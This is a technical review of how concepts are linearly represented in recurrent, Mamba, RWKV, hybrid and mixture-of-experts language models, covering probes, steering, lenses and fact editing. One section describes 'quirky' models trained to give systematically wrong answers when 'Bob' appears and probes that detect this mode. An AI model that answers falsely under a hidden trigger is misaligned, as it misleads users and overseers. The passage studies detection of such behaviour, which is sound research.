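# Linear concept representations in state-space, recurrent and mixture-of-experts language models

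## Concept directions and the model designs compared

A language model represents a concept linearly when the concept, such as whether a sentence is positive or negative, varies along one fixed direction in the space of the model's internal vectors. A simple classifier can then read the concept from those vectors, and adding a fixed vector while the model runs can change how the concept appears in the output. Most of the evidence comes from dense transformers, which use attention to combine information from different words and use all their parameters for every word. Recurrent models compress the preceding text into a memory of fixed size, hybrid models combine recurrent layers with attention, and mixture-of-experts models send each word through only a few of many parallel subnetworks. Researchers have repeated several of the transformer experiments on these designs. If the same kind of direction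 appears in all of them, attention probably does not produce it, and the task of predicting text becomes a more likely cause.

### From text to vectors and back

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In an example from Braun (2025), *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, a tokenizer turns the word "cat" into the number 1777, and an embedding matrix turns that number into a list of numbers, the token's activation vector. The vector has a few hundred entries in small models and several thousand in larger ones. Each layer of the transformer then changes the vector, partly by mixing in information from earlier tokens.

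In most current designs a layer adds to the vector and does not replace it. If h_ℓ is the vector that enters layer ℓ and F_ℓ is what the layer computes, then

h_(ℓ+1) = h_ℓ + F_ℓ(h_ℓ)

The residual stream is a running sum, stored as one vector per token, that every layer reads and adds to. If a researcher adds a vector at layer 10, it is therefore still part of the sum at the last layer, although it also affects what the layers in between add. Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2025), in *Do Transformer Interpretability Methods Transfer to RNNs?*, point out that modern recurrent models also have a residual stream, so methods that need only a residual stream should carry over to them.

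After the last layer, the model rescales the vector and multiplies it by the unembedding, a matrix that gives one score per token in the vocabulary. Each score is the dot product of the vector and that token's entries in the matrix, which is the sum of the products of their matching entries. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. The model picks a token from this distribution, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

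### Reading a concept, steering it, and using it

A concept direction is a fixed vector in a model's activation space along which one concept varies. For a direction f of length one, Braun writes any activation z as z = z_⊥ + αf. Here z_⊥ is the part of z perpendicular to f, and α, the dot product of z and f, measures how strongly the concept is present.

Papers that report a concept direction can mean different things by it. Some mean that a linear probe, which is a linear classifier trained on activations, can tell examples with the concept from examples without it. Some mean that adding a steering vector to the activations while the model runs changes the model's behaviour. Others mean that the model relies on the direction when it processes ordinary text. These claims often appear together, but evidence for one is not by itself evidence for the others.

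A small invented example shows why. Suppose activations had only two entries, and a model read four positive and four negative reviews:

| | Positive reviews | Negative reviews |
|---|---|---|
| | (8, 4) | (5, 4) |
| | (4, 2) | (1, 2) |
| | (7, 5) | (4, 5) |
| | (5, 1) | (2, 1) |
| Mean | (6, 3) | (3, 3) |

The difference in means is the mean activation on examples with a concept minus the mean on examples without it, here (6, 3) − (3, 3) = (3, 0). A probe can score each activation by its dot product with (3, 0). The positive reviews score 24, 12, 21 and 15, and the negative ones 15, 3, 12 and 6. A threshold halfway between the two groups' average scores classifies six of the eight correctly. Researchers often summarise a probe by its AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, where 0.5 is guessing. Here the AUROC is 0.875, counting ties as half.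 Steering adds the same vector to an activation, which moves the negative review at (2, 1) to (5, 1), where one of the positive reviews lies.

Both groups spread out along the upward diagonal, so a probe direction that tilts against this spread separates them better. With (5, −4), the positive reviews score 24, 12, 15 and 21 and the negative ones 9, −3, 0 and 6, so the probe makes no mistakes. This direction is the Fisher discriminant, which corrects the difference in means for the variation within each group. It works badly as a steering vector because it moves the review at (2, 1) to (7, −3), where no review of either kind lies.

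*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) reports something similar in real models. Sadeghi and Becker built a continuous series of directions between a regularised version of this discriminant and the difference in means, then tested every direction in the series as both a probe and a steering vector for truthfulness and sentiment in three models. Stronger steering also has larger side effects, so they compared directions at an equal side effect, measured as the change in the model's predictions on neutral sentences. In all three models, the best probe and the best steering vector were different directions. The best steering vector was closer to the difference in means in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, but its exact position was less stable. For sentiment, a direction partway along the series steered 27 to 56% more strongly than the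 difference in means, but this gain shrank or vanished when the probe and the steering test used matched texts. The difference in means is therefore a sensible default for steering, though not always the best choice.

The theoretical paper *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) makes the same separation in its mathematics, using one vector to store a feature and a different one to read it.

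Sometimes steering works where reading fails altogether, or the reverse. In *Steerable but Not Decodable*, a single-author preprint, Nadaf (2026) tested 12 simple tasks, such as giving antonyms or capital cities, on six transformers. Nadaf steered with the difference in means between prompts with worked examples of the task and prompts without them, and read with the logit lens, which applies the model's unembedding to a middle layer to see whether the right answer is already among the top tokens. In 10 of the 72 pairings of task and model, steering worked although the logit lens found nothing. In 3, the logit lens found the answer although steering failed. Part of this gap comes from the reading method, since the logit lens is weaker than a trained probe, and a small nonlinear probe recovered the answer in five of the 10 cases where only steering had worked. *Decodable but Not Corrected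 by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) reports that information about language models' medical errors could be read, but a fixed steering vector did not correct the output.

It is harder to establish whether the model itself uses a direction. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) distinguish the formation of a representation from its use, and note that a probe gives evidence only of formation. To show use, they ask for an intervention that produces the corresponding change in the output. Steering is a rather blunt intervention. Earlier work by Makelov and colleagues, which Nadaf cites, found that a steering vector can act through "dormant pathways", routes disconnected from where the information appears to be. Successful steering therefore proves that a direction can change the output, but not that the model normally uses it. Better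 evidence of use comes from removing the concept's normal value, or swapping it for the value from another text, and checking that the output changes to match.

### Weak and strong forms of the hypothesis

The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that models encode concepts as directions. The weak form applies to some concepts, and the strong form to all or nearly all. Braun calls a version of the strong form that also requires independent and context-free directions "almost certainly false" for transformers, and Lee and colleagues list several counterexamples. Two transformers, GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B, arrange the days of the week in a circle. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024), by Engels and colleagues, distinguishes nonlinear features from features that merely need more than one dimension. Linear methods can still find the plane that contains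 a circle, but the circle contradicts the older assumption that every concept lies along a single line.

The weak form has the opposite problem, because almost nothing could refute it. If a concept turns out not to be linear, a defender can say it was never one of the "some". Lee and colleagues propose replacing the general claim with specific ones, each about a particular model, location within it, concept and test dataset. The choice of concept alone can decide the result. In a study they cite, Nanda and colleagues examined a small transformer that had learned the board game Othello from lists of moves. Linear probes for "black" and "white" pieces reached only 62 to 75% accuracy, while probes for "mine" and "yours" reached 99%.

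In Lee and colleagues' summary of the evidence, every language model with a linear representation is a transformer. The only recurrent language model, a GRU, is listed among the counterexamples.

Unlike probes and differences in means, a sparse autoencoder does not need labelled examples of a concept chosen in advance. It is a small network trained to rewrite activations as a sum of a few learned directions, called features. In the usual formula, given in *Towards Universality* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2024), the strength of feature i for an activation x is f_i = ReLU(w_i · x + b_i), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The reconstruction is the sum of each strength times that feature's output direction. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the total of the strengths, which pushes most of them to zero for any given token. Wang and colleagues trained autoencoders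 with 24,576 features on activations with 768 entries. The researcher then works out what a feature stands for by looking at the texts that activate it. Because the method can only return a sum of directions, finding such features is weak evidence for the linear hypothesis. The method is more useful for comparing two models, because it does not depend on how either one is built.

### How each design moves information between tokens

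To predict the next token, a model has to bring information from earlier tokens into the current token's vector, and the designs differ most in how they do this.

In a dense transformer, attention moves information between tokens. Each attention layer computes a query, a key and a value vector for every token. It takes the dot product of the current token's query with the key of every token up to and including itself, turns the results into weights with a softmax, and adds the weighted sum of the values to the residual stream. A feed-forward network, or MLP, then processes each token separately. The model keeps all keys and values, so every earlier token stays individually available. Tan, Shen and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models* that memory use therefore grows with the length of the text, and the number of comparisons grows with the square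 of that length.

Recurrent models keep a recurrent state, a fixed-size memory that a recurrent layer carries from one token to the next. In older recurrent neural networks (RNNs), such as the LSTM and the GRU, gates control this memory. A gate is a vector of numbers between 0 and 1 that the network computes from the current input and the previous state. In a GRU the update is

s_t = (1 − z_t) ∘ s_(t−1) + z_t ∘ ŝ_t

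where s_t is the state after token t, z_t is the gate, ŝ_t is a proposed new state and ∘ multiplies entry by entry. Where the gate is near 0 the old content survives, and where it is near 1 the new content overwrites it. The proposed state itself depends on the old state through a nonlinear function, so the whole update is nonlinear. The LSTM has a separate memory cell and more gates, but works on the same principle. In their classic form these networks have no residual stream, and the model predicts directly from the state of the top layer.

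Mamba is the best-known state-space model, a language model whose layers update the recurrent state linearly at each token. Wang and colleagues set out its block in steps. The block first projects the residual stream to a new vector. A short convolution then mixes this vector with those of the few tokens just before it, and a nonlinear function turns the result into c_t. The state follows the rule

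s_t = A(c_t) ∘ s_(t−1) + B(c_t)

where A sets how much of the old state to keep and B what to write. Both depend on the current input, which is why the design is called selective, but neither depends on the old state. For a given input, then, the new state is a linear function of the old one, and this lets Mamba train on all tokens in parallel where a GRU must go through them in order. The block finally reads from the state, multiplies the result by a gate and adds it to the residual stream. It has no separate feed-forward network, so the 130-million-parameter Mamba that Wang and colleagues studied has 24 layers where a transformer of similar size has 12. A researcher who wants to intervene on Mamba's memory has two parts to choose from, the state and the convolution's short record of recent tokens.

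Like a transformer layer, each RWKV layer has two modules. The time-mixing module combines information across tokens, and the channel-mixing module works much like the feed-forward network. Paulo and colleagues describe time mixing as a form of linear attention. Linear attention drops the softmax over earlier tokens, so the model can add keys and values to a running total instead of storing each one. RWKV's state is a vector in version 4 and a set of matrices in version 5.

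Gated DeltaNet also stores keys and values in a matrix, with a more careful rule for writing. Its memory S_t returns a value when multiplied by a key, and the update is

S_t = α_t S_(t−1) + β_t (v_t − α_t S_(t−1) k_t) k_tᵀ

Here k_t and v_t are the current key and value, and α_t and β_t are numbers between 0 and 1. The layer multiplies the old memory by α_t. It then computes what the reduced memory would return for k_t, subtracts that from v_t, and stores only the difference, scaled by β_t. If β_t is 1 and the key has length one, the memory then returns v_t for that key, whereas a plain running total would return a mixture of v_t and whatever it had already stored for that key.

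Hybrid models combine recurrent layers with attention layers, though Tan and colleagues also include mixtures of different kinds of attention. Jamba has roughly one attention layer for every seven Mamba layers, and Qwen3.8-27B has one for every three Gated DeltaNet layers. The two kinds of layer may specialise. *Who Asks, Who Answers* (2026) concludes that attention performs the retrieval while linear attention helps determine what it retrieves. Qwen3.5-9B, one of the three models in Sadeghi and Becker's study, also comes from a hybrid family, so the difference between the best probe and the best steering vector also occurs outside dense transformers.

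A mixture-of-experts layer changes a different part of the model. It usually replaces the feed-forward network and leaves the movement of information between tokens to the attention or recurrent layers. Li (2026), in *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models*, gives the standard form. A router computes a score for each expert from the token's vector x, keeps the k highest scores, and turns them into weights g_i with a softmax. The output is

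y = x + Σ g_i E_i(x)

where the sum runs over the chosen experts and E_i(x) is the output of expert i. Mixtral, for instance, has eight experts per layer and uses two for each token, and some other designs add shared experts that process every token. Because the expert outputs go into the same residual stream, a researcher can look for concept directions there in the usual way. Two tokens that express the same concept may have passed through entirely different experts, however, and nothing in the formula guarantees that those experts write the concept along the same direction.

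A single model can combine these designs. *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026) describes Jamba as interleaving attention with Mamba layers and replacing some of its feed-forward networks with experts. Tan and colleagues compared eleven leading open-weight models on 22 September 2026. Ten activate only part of their parameters for each token, which marks them as mixture-of-experts models. Five mix recurrent layers with attention, and none is purely recurrent.

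These designs all turn their last vector into token probabilities with an unembedding and a softmax, and all but the older RNNs normally have a residual stream. These shared features make it harder to tell what causes linear directions to appear.

| Design | What it keeps of earlier tokens | Processing of each token on its own | Residual stream | Softmax output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense transformer | Keys and values of every token; grows with the text | Feed-forward network | Yes | Yes |
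| LSTM, GRU | Fixed-size state with gates and a nonlinear update | No separate module | Usually not | Yes |
| Mamba | Fixed-size state with a linear, input-dependent update, plus the last few tokens | Inside the same block | Yes | Yes |
| RWKV | Fixed-size state: a vector in version 4, matrices in version 5 | Channel mixing | Yes | Yes |
| Gated DeltaNet | Fixed-size matrix that stores corrections | Feed-forward network or experts | Yes | Yes |
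| Hybrid | Fixed-size states in the recurrent layers, keys and values in the attention layers | Usually a feed-forward network or experts | Yes | Yes |
| Mixture-of-experts | Depends on its attention or recurrent layers | A few experts that the router picks for each token | Yes | Yes |

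## Reading concepts from recurrent language models

Some of the evidence for linear representations in recurrent networks is older than the transformer, although Lee and colleagues' survey attributes such representations only to transformers. The early recurrent networks have no attention and usually no residual stream, so if a linear classifier can read a concept from one of them, that kind of linearity doesn't require either.

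### Sentiment and grammar in early recurrent networks

In the first result, from 2013, Mikolov, Yih and Zweig answered analogy questions by doing arithmetic on the word vectors that a recurrent language model had learned. Taking the vector for "king", subtracting "man" and adding "woman" gives a vector whose nearest word is "queen", so the step from "man" to "woman" behaves like a gender direction. But these vectors come from the model's input matrix, where each word has the same vector in every text, so the analogies are evidence of linear structure in the vocabulary, not in the recurrent state. Models without recurrence later learned word vectors with the same property.

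Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017), in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, examined a recurrent model's state directly. They trained a one-layer variant of the LSTM with 4,096 units on more than 82 million Amazon product reviews. They trained it only to predict the next byte of text (roughly the next character), without sentiment labels. They then ran the model over each text in a sentiment dataset and trained a logistic regression classifier on the final contents of its memory cell. The classifier labelled 91.8% of sentences from film reviews correctly, compared with 90.2% for the best earlier system, an ensemble of 30 models.

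Almost all of that accuracy came from one unit. On longer film reviews from IMDB, a threshold on this unit alone gave 92.30% accuracy, compared with 92.88% for a classifier that used all 4,096 units. The unit is a concept direction that lies along one axis of the state space. The LSTM's design may favour this arrangement, since its gates act on each unit separately and can preserve one while erasing others. Radford and colleagues did not test that explanation.

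They did test whether the unit affects what the model writes, by fixing it at 1 or −1 during generation. The model then produced mostly positive or mostly negative reviews, although some of the negative ones contained positive sentences. They give only sample reviews, with no count of how often this worked, so it is hard to say how reliable the effect is. The test also covers only one concept, in a model trained only on product reviews, where sentiment helps to predict nearly every sentence. On Yelp's reviews of businesses, more labelled data barely improved the classifier after about the first ten examples. With the full dataset it reached 95.22%, slightly less than the 95.64% of a linear classifier that used only common word sequences.

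Grammatical number poses a different problem because the network must retain the subject's number until it reaches the verb. In "The dogs near the house bark", the singular noun "house" comes between the subject and the verb and can mislead the model. In *Under the Hood*, Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues (2018) looked for number in an LSTM language model with two layers of 650 units. They trained classifiers to predict from the activations at each word whether the main verb would be singular or plural. For the second layer's memory cell, accuracy averaged 91% on sentences where the model later gave the correct verb form the higher probability, and 65% where it gave the wrong form the higher probability.

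Giulianelli and colleagues then trained a separate classifier for each word position and tested it at all the others, using sentences with five words between subject and verb. The classifiers from the subject's and verb's positions did badly elsewhere, while those from the five positions in between worked about equally well on one another's data. They conclude that the network stores number in at least two forms, a short-lived one around the subject and then a more stable one. This only partly supports the linear hypothesis, since each form may well be linear but no single fixed vector covers the whole sentence. A single probe trained on all positions would hide the change.

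When the model chose the wrong verb, the trouble had usually started early. The classifiers were already less accurate at the subject, and just after the misleading noun they fell below chance, which suggests that the state now held that noun's number instead. Giulianelli and colleagues therefore corrected the state at the subject. They ran the classifier there, computed how its error changes with each entry of the activation, and moved the activation a small step in the direction that reduces the error. If the classifier is a logistic regression, the usual choice for this method, the step has a simple form:

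x′ = x − η(p − y)w

Here x is the activation, w is the classifier's weight vector, p is its predicted probability of "plural", and y is the correct answer, 1 for plural and 0 for singular. The step size η was 0.5. The correction always lies along w, so it is a steering vector whose length depends on how wrong the classifier was.

After this one step, the model processed the rest of the sentence as usual. Its accuracy on the verb rose from 78.1 to 85.4%. On nonsense sentences, in which random words of the same grammatical type replace the originals so that meaning cannot help, it rose from 70.7 to 75.6%. In one example, "An official estimate issued in 2003", the model had scored "suggest" slightly higher than "suggests" (−5.70 against −5.75). After the correction, "suggest" scored −6.44 and "suggests" −5.69, while the scores for the words in between hardly changed.

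The experimenters supplied the correct answer, so this method can't be used to improve a language model, but the result is fairly good evidence that the model uses the information it stores about grammatical number. Number also became easier to read from the gates, which were not edited directly, and this improvement lasted until the verb. Not every early recurrent model works this way, since one small GRU distinguishes stored tokens by a vector's magnitude rather than its direction.

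### True answers in models trained to give false ones

Like transformers, Mamba and RWKV have a residual stream, which allows a closer comparison. In *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024) compared Mamba 2.8b with BTLM-3b, a transformer of similar size trained on the same text collection. The appendix of this preprint, later published as a 2025 conference paper, gives results for each task.

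When a model is about to answer correctly, a probe for truth may succeed by detecting the coming answer. To separate truth from the model's output, Paulo and colleagues used "quirky" models, a design by Mallen and Belrose. A quirky model is trained to answer correctly when the name "Alice" appears in the prompt and to make a systematic mistake when "Bob" appears. They fine-tuned eleven quirky versions of each model, one for each of eleven tasks with two possible answers, such as judging sentiment or checking a sum.

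Paulo and colleagues trained the probes only on easy questions with "Alice" in the prompt, using the correct answers as labels, and tested them on hard questions with "Bob" in the prompt. A probe that had only learned to predict the model's output would reproduce Bob's mistakes, while one that had found the model's representation of the truth would still pick out the correct answers. All the probes read the residual stream, and the table shows their average AUROC over the eleven tasks.

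| Probe | Mamba 2.8b | BTLM-3b |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Logistic regression | 0.76 | 0.69 |
| Fisher discriminant | 0.72 | 0.66 |
| Logistic regression on contrast pairs | 0.76 | 0.71 |
| Contrast-consistent search | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Contrastive clustering | 0.71 | 0.68 |

The last three methods use contrast pairs, which are the activations for the same question with two opposite answers attached. Contrast-consistent search and contrastive clustering need no labels and look for a direction that separates the two activations in each pair.

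One of these figures differs from the published one. The preprint's main table gives the transformer, BTLM, 0.52 for logistic regression on contrast pairs, which would mean that the method fails on BTLM and works on Mamba. But the eleven results for that row in the appendix average 0.71. The entry for squaring, next to the average, is 0.52, so someone probably copied the wrong column. The AAAI version by Paulo and colleagues still prints 0.52. Both versions contain a similar error in an anomaly detector's score for Mamba with the Fisher discriminant, where the main table has 0.82 but the appendix results average 0.79.

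Mamba does slightly better than BTLM with every probe in the table. But with the difference in means, almost all of this lead comes from one task, science questions, where Mamba scores 0.91 and BTLM 0.67. Without that task, Mamba averages 0.77 and BTLM 0.76. With logistic regression, multiplication accounts for almost half the gap, with Mamba scoring 0.83 and BTLM 0.48. There was only one fine-tuned model per task and design, and the tables give no margins of error, so it seems safest to conclude that the probes work about equally well in both designs.

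The order of the methods is more informative, because the three that use plain labels rank the same way in both models. The difference in means transfers best and the Fisher discriminant worst. The discriminant corrects for variation within each group, but it learned that correction only from easy questions with "Alice" in the prompt. If hard questions with "Bob" vary in other ways, the correction may do more harm than good. The difference in means makes no such correction, so it would avoid this problem.

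Probes on both models stay near chance on modular arithmetic and squaring, with the difference in means scoring 0.49 and 0.52 for Mamba and 0.55 and 0.54 for BTLM. On hard modular arithmetic, Mamba's own output reaches an AUROC of only 0.59 even when "Alice" is in the prompt, so there was little knowledge for a probe to find. On squaring, the output reaches 0.77, so Mamba evidently has some of that knowledge, but the probes could not read it at the layer Paulo and colleagues tested.

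Multiplication shows the opposite pattern. The difference-in-means probe scores 0.87 in Mamba, whereas the model's own output on hard questions with "Alice" scores 0.63. The corresponding scores for BTLM are 0.85 and 0.60. The probe may score higher because it detects knowledge that is missing from the model's output, or because it detects a cue that merely correlates with correct answers, such as a plausible last digit. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

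When Paulo and colleagues trained the two label-free methods on prompts of all kinds, contrast-consistent search fell to 0.54 in both models. Contrastive clustering scored higher, at 0.69 for Mamba and 0.66 for BTLM. Without labels, such a method has no basis for separating the two answers by truth rather than by some other difference, and this weakness appears in both designs.

They also used the probes to detect when a model was in its "Bob" mode. For each question they collected the probe's outputs from every layer into one vector x, and computed how far it lies from the vectors for easy questions with "Alice":

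d(x) = √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ))

where μ is the mean of those vectors and Σ their covariance matrix, so a deviation counts for more in a direction where the ordinary vectors hardly vary. With the appendix's corrected figure, this distance told hard "Bob" questions from hard "Alice" ones with an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.82 in Mamba and 0.81 to 0.85 in BTLM. The transformer was ahead for all six probes, which is one more reason not to read much into Mamba's lead on the main test.

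These results concern only reading concepts. Paulo and colleagues also steered both models by adding vectors, but did not use the directions that the quirky probes found, so it is still unknown whether Mamba uses those directions when it answers.

### Reading the next token from middle layers

Two other tools, the logit lens and the tuned lens, read the model's developing guess at the next token. As in Nadaf's experiments, the logit lens applies the unembedding directly to a middle layer's vector h_ℓ, and so ignores whatever the later layers will add:

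LogitLens(h_ℓ) = LayerNorm[h_ℓ] W_U

LayerNorm is the usual rescaling step and W_U the unembedding. This works badly if earlier layers arrange information differently from the last one. The tuned lens therefore first passes the vector through a translation that it learns separately for each layer:

TunedLens_ℓ(h_ℓ) = LogitLens(A_ℓ h_ℓ + b_ℓ)

Training adjusts the matrix A_ℓ and the vector b_ℓ to bring the decoded probabilities as close as possible to the model's final ones. Apart from the rescaling, a tuned lens is a linear classifier with one class per token in the vocabulary.

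Paulo and colleagues trained tuned lenses for three sizes of Mamba and for a 3-billion-parameter RWKV-v4. They judged the lenses by perplexity, which is lower when a lens predicts the actual next token better. In both architectures the tuned lens beat the logit lens at every layer and improved steadily with depth, as it does in transformers. The next token is therefore represented almost linearly well before the last layer. This is less surprising than a linear direction for truth, because the unembedding has to read the next token linearly and the residual stream carries contributions from early layers directly to it.

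Under both lenses, Mamba's early layers decode to the token the model has just read instead of the next one. This is probably because Mamba ties its embeddings, using the same matrix E to turn tokens into vectors at the input and vectors into scores at the output. Before the first layer, the residual vector for a token x is its row of the matrix, E_x. Ignoring the rescaling, the logit lens then gives each token v the score E_v · E_x, which is usually highest when v is x. Since text rarely repeats a token immediately, the lens's top prediction is confident but usually wrong. RWKV-v4 has separate input and output matrices, and the logit lens works much better on its early layers, although results for the two models are similar in later layers.

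At every model size, Mamba's tuned lens also has higher perplexity than those of RWKV and the transformer Pythia at the same relative depth. Paulo and colleagues suspect the tied embeddings here too. That explanation is less certain, because the tuned lens can learn a translation away from the input token, and they did not compare it with a Mamba with untied embeddings. Before comparing two designs layer by layer, it is worth checking whether both have tied embeddings, since a difference between the designs may come from the embeddings rather than from recurrence.

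### Factual relations in Mamba

A fact such as "Michael Jordan professionally played basketball" connects a subject to an answer through a relation, here "plays the sport of". A single direction cannot represent this relation, because the answer depends on the subject. A matrix could represent it if multiplying the subject's vector by the matrix gave the vector of the right answer. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba*, Sen Sharma, Atkinson and Bau (2024) tested this idea on Mamba-2.8b and on Pythia-2.8b, a transformer of the same size, using a method that Hernandez and colleagues had developed for transformers.

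Let s be the residual vector at the last token of the subject, taken from a middle layer, and let F(s) be what the rest of the model computes from it for a given relation. Near any example subject s_i, a smooth function is approximately linear:

F(s) ≈ F(s_i) + J_i (s − s_i)

The matrix J_i, called the Jacobian, records how much each entry of the output changes when each entry of s_i changes slightly. Sen Sharma and colleagues averaged J_i and the constant part F(s_i) − J_i s_i over just five examples of a relation, which gives a matrix J and a vector b. The approximation for every other subject is then

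F(s) ≈ β J_ρ s + b

where J_ρ keeps only the ρ strongest directions of J and β scales the result. They chose β, ρ and the layer by a search over many values. The score, which they call faithfulness, is the share of a relation's facts that still come out correctly when this one formula replaces the model's own computation.

Mamba scored above 50% on 10 of the 26 factual relations in the test, and Pythia on a similar number, 11. In both models, the relations that failed were typically those with many possible answers. Part of this pattern is due to the scoring, because guessing would reach 50% on a relation with only two possible answers. Still, most of the relations in each model have no good linear approximation, which is evidence for the weak form of the linear hypothesis and against the strong one.

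To find where Mamba recalls a fact, Sen Sharma and colleagues swapped activations between prompts. They ran the model on "Michael Jordan professionally played" and stored its activations, then ran it again with Pelé as the subject, so that the answer became soccer. In a third run, also with Pelé, they put back a single stored activation and measured how much of the probability of "basketball" returned:

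effect = (p_patched − p_Pelé) / (p_Jordan − p_Pelé)

An effect of 0 means that the activation made no difference, and 1 means that it fully restored the original probability. Across 400 facts, the most important vector in early and middle layers was the one at the last token of the subject. After layer 46 of 64, it was the one at the end of the prompt, where the model has to produce the answer. The same two positions matter in transformers, though the shift between them is more gradual in Pythia.

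The designs differ more inside the layers. In a transformer, the feed-forward networks act at the subject and attention acts at the end of the prompt. In Mamba, the output of the recurrent memory matters mainly at the end, as attention does, but no component works only at the subject. W_o, the matrix that writes each block's result into the residual stream, is important in both places.

Sen Sharma and colleagues also inserted false facts with an existing technique called ROME, which changes a single weight matrix. The change is a matrix of rank one, and any such matrix Δ can be written as d aᵀ, so for an input x

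Δx = (a · x) d

The edit adds a direction, d, to the matrix's output in proportion to how far the input lies along another direction, a. ROME sets a to pick out the subject, for example Emmanuel Macron, and d to make the model complete "Emmanuel Macron is the President of" with "England". If this works without side effects, the model's subjects and facts must be fairly well separated by direction, at least in the input and output of that matrix.

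An edit should make the new answer more likely than the old one, still work when the prompt is reworded, and leave answers about similar subjects unchanged. Sen Sharma and colleagues combined these three measures into one score and tried 2,000 edits in each layer. They tested three matrices in the Mamba block: W_a, which feeds the convolution and the recurrent memory; W_g, which controls the gate; and W_o. All three gave high scores over a range of early and middle layers, and W_o worked best. Edits to W_a in the early layers often failed when the prompt was reworded. Edits to W_g failed abruptly in some middle layers, and edits to both W_g and W_o became less effective after about layer 43, which fits the handover seen in the swapping experiment.

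A successful edit does not prove that the model stored the original fact in the edited matrix, W_o. Sen Sharma and colleagues cite work on transformers in which the best places to edit were not the places where swapping activations had the largest effect. The editing results are therefore stronger evidence that Mamba can read and write facts along directions than that it normally uses W_o to do so.

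In a transformer, researchers can block the path from one token to another by setting a single attention score to minus infinity. This standard experiment does not carry over to Mamba, where the convolution spreads each token over the next three positions and a nonlinear function follows, so information still gets through when a single path is removed. Sen Sharma and colleagues instead cut a token off from all later ones by replacing its input to the convolution with an average value. Doing this to the words that state the relation, in the early and middle layers, reduced the probability of the correct answer by up to half. Cutting off the subject did the most damage in the very early layers and again in layers 43 to 48, where they had located the handover in the swapping experiment.

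Based on these parallels, Sen Sharma and colleagues speculate that predicting text from left to right causes models of any architecture to recall facts at the end of the subject, since that is the first point at which a model has enough text to identify who the sentence is about. Their suggestion concerns where recall happens and would not explain why 10 relations in Mamba are close to linear and 16 are not.

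### Reading the recurrent state of newer models

The probes, lenses and linear maps described so far for Mamba and RWKV all read the residual stream. None of them read the recurrent state, which transformers lack, although Paulo and colleagues steered both architectures by adding vectors to it. Later probing of that state is still rare, with little published work of this kind on RWKV-7 or on xLSTM, a modern extension of the LSTM. Two studies from 2026 probe the state in Mamba, and their results at first seem to conflict.

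In *Lost in State Space*, Wagh and Singh (2026) trained small classifiers on Mamba-130M without changing the model. The classifiers had one hidden layer, so they were not strictly linear. A classifier using the average of Mamba's outputs over all tokens distinguished positive from negative sentences with 84.4% accuracy, compared with 87.7% for RoBERTa, a transformer of similar size that reads text in both directions. A classifier using the final recurrent state could not distinguish grammatical from ungrammatical sentences. It put all 1,043 test sentences in the same class in each of three training runs.

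Wagh and Singh explain this by arguing that the classifier receives a practically constant input, because the states for unrelated sentences point in almost exactly the same direction (average cosine similarity 0.9999). This explanation does not fit their other results very well. Classifiers reached 79.0% accuracy on sentiment from the same kind of state, in a test with about as many positive as negative sentences, so the state cannot have been constant. In another of their tests, one set of Mamba's token outputs also had a cosine similarity of 0.9999, and classifiers could read sentiment from outputs of that type.

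A concept can have a linear direction even when the vectors have a high cosine similarity. The vectors (100, 1) and (100, −1) have a similarity of 0.9998, yet the sign of the second entry separates them. A large component shared by all sentences can push the similarity close to 1 without removing the small differences between them, although it may make a classifier harder to train. Wagh and Singh also averaged over one dimension of the state before training the classifier, which could have removed some of the information.

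Wang and Reid (2026), in *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember*, kept the whole state and used larger models, including Mamba-2 with 2.7 billion parameters. They computed Jacobians, as in the test of factual relations, and averaged them over 1,000 ordinary Wikipedia passages, rather than training a classifier on labelled concepts. This gives one fixed matrix J per layer, which describes how a small change in the state affects the final residual vectors at the current token and later ones. They multiplied a state s by J and decoded the result with the model's own normalisation and unembedding. In effect, each vocabulary token v gets a fixed direction in the state, proportional to Jᵀ W_U[v], where W_U[v] is the token's unembedding vector.

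Their test uses concepts that the model needs on the way to an answer but does not have to output. One prompt asks what lies north of the US state where the Space Needle is. The answer is Canada, and the concept that Wang and Reid look for is Seattle. For every such concept they take its best rank among all vocabulary tokens in any layer. The score then summarises how often this rank is within the top k, for k from 1 to 100, and a perfect readout would score 1. These are the results for Mamba-2 on four of the six kinds of task:

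| Task | Residual stream | Recurrent state |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning in several steps | 0.475 | 0.557 |
| Order of operations | 0.460 | 0.795 |
| Correcting a typing error | 0.303 | 0.706 |
| Association | 0.058 | 0.237 |

The state also did better on the other two tasks, and it beat the logit lens and the tuned lens on all six. Taking the best rank over 63 layers is generous, since it gives a readout 63 chances to find the right word, so Wang and Reid repeated the test with the entries of the state shuffled. On multi-step reasoning, the residual stream and the real state together scored 0.679, while the residual stream and a shuffled state scored 0.431, less than the residual stream alone. The gain therefore depends on the arrangement of the state's content. The evidence is much weaker on poetry, where the state scored 0.101 and the shuffled control scored only 0.052 less.

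Mamba-1 and two versions of Mamba-3 gave similar results. The state did better than the residual stream on five of six tasks in Mamba-1 and one version of Mamba-3, and on four of six in the other version. Some of these differences may be due to chance, since Wang and Reid counted wins without testing each one for significance. They also found that edits along these directions changed which concept a model named more reliably than they changed answers that depend on that concept.

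The two studies are compatible if the failure in Mamba-130M comes from its small size, the averaging or the choice of concept. Grammaticality is fairly abstract and no single vocabulary token stands for it, whereas Wang and Reid looked only for concepts that have their own token. Mamba's state therefore contains linearly readable concepts, but the best evidence is for concepts that the model could also output as its next word. In *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers* (2026), one Mamba feature responds to web addresses, timestamps and hyphens alike. This single case hints that a fixed-size state might mix other kinds of information together.

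## Steering Mamba and RWKV with added vectors

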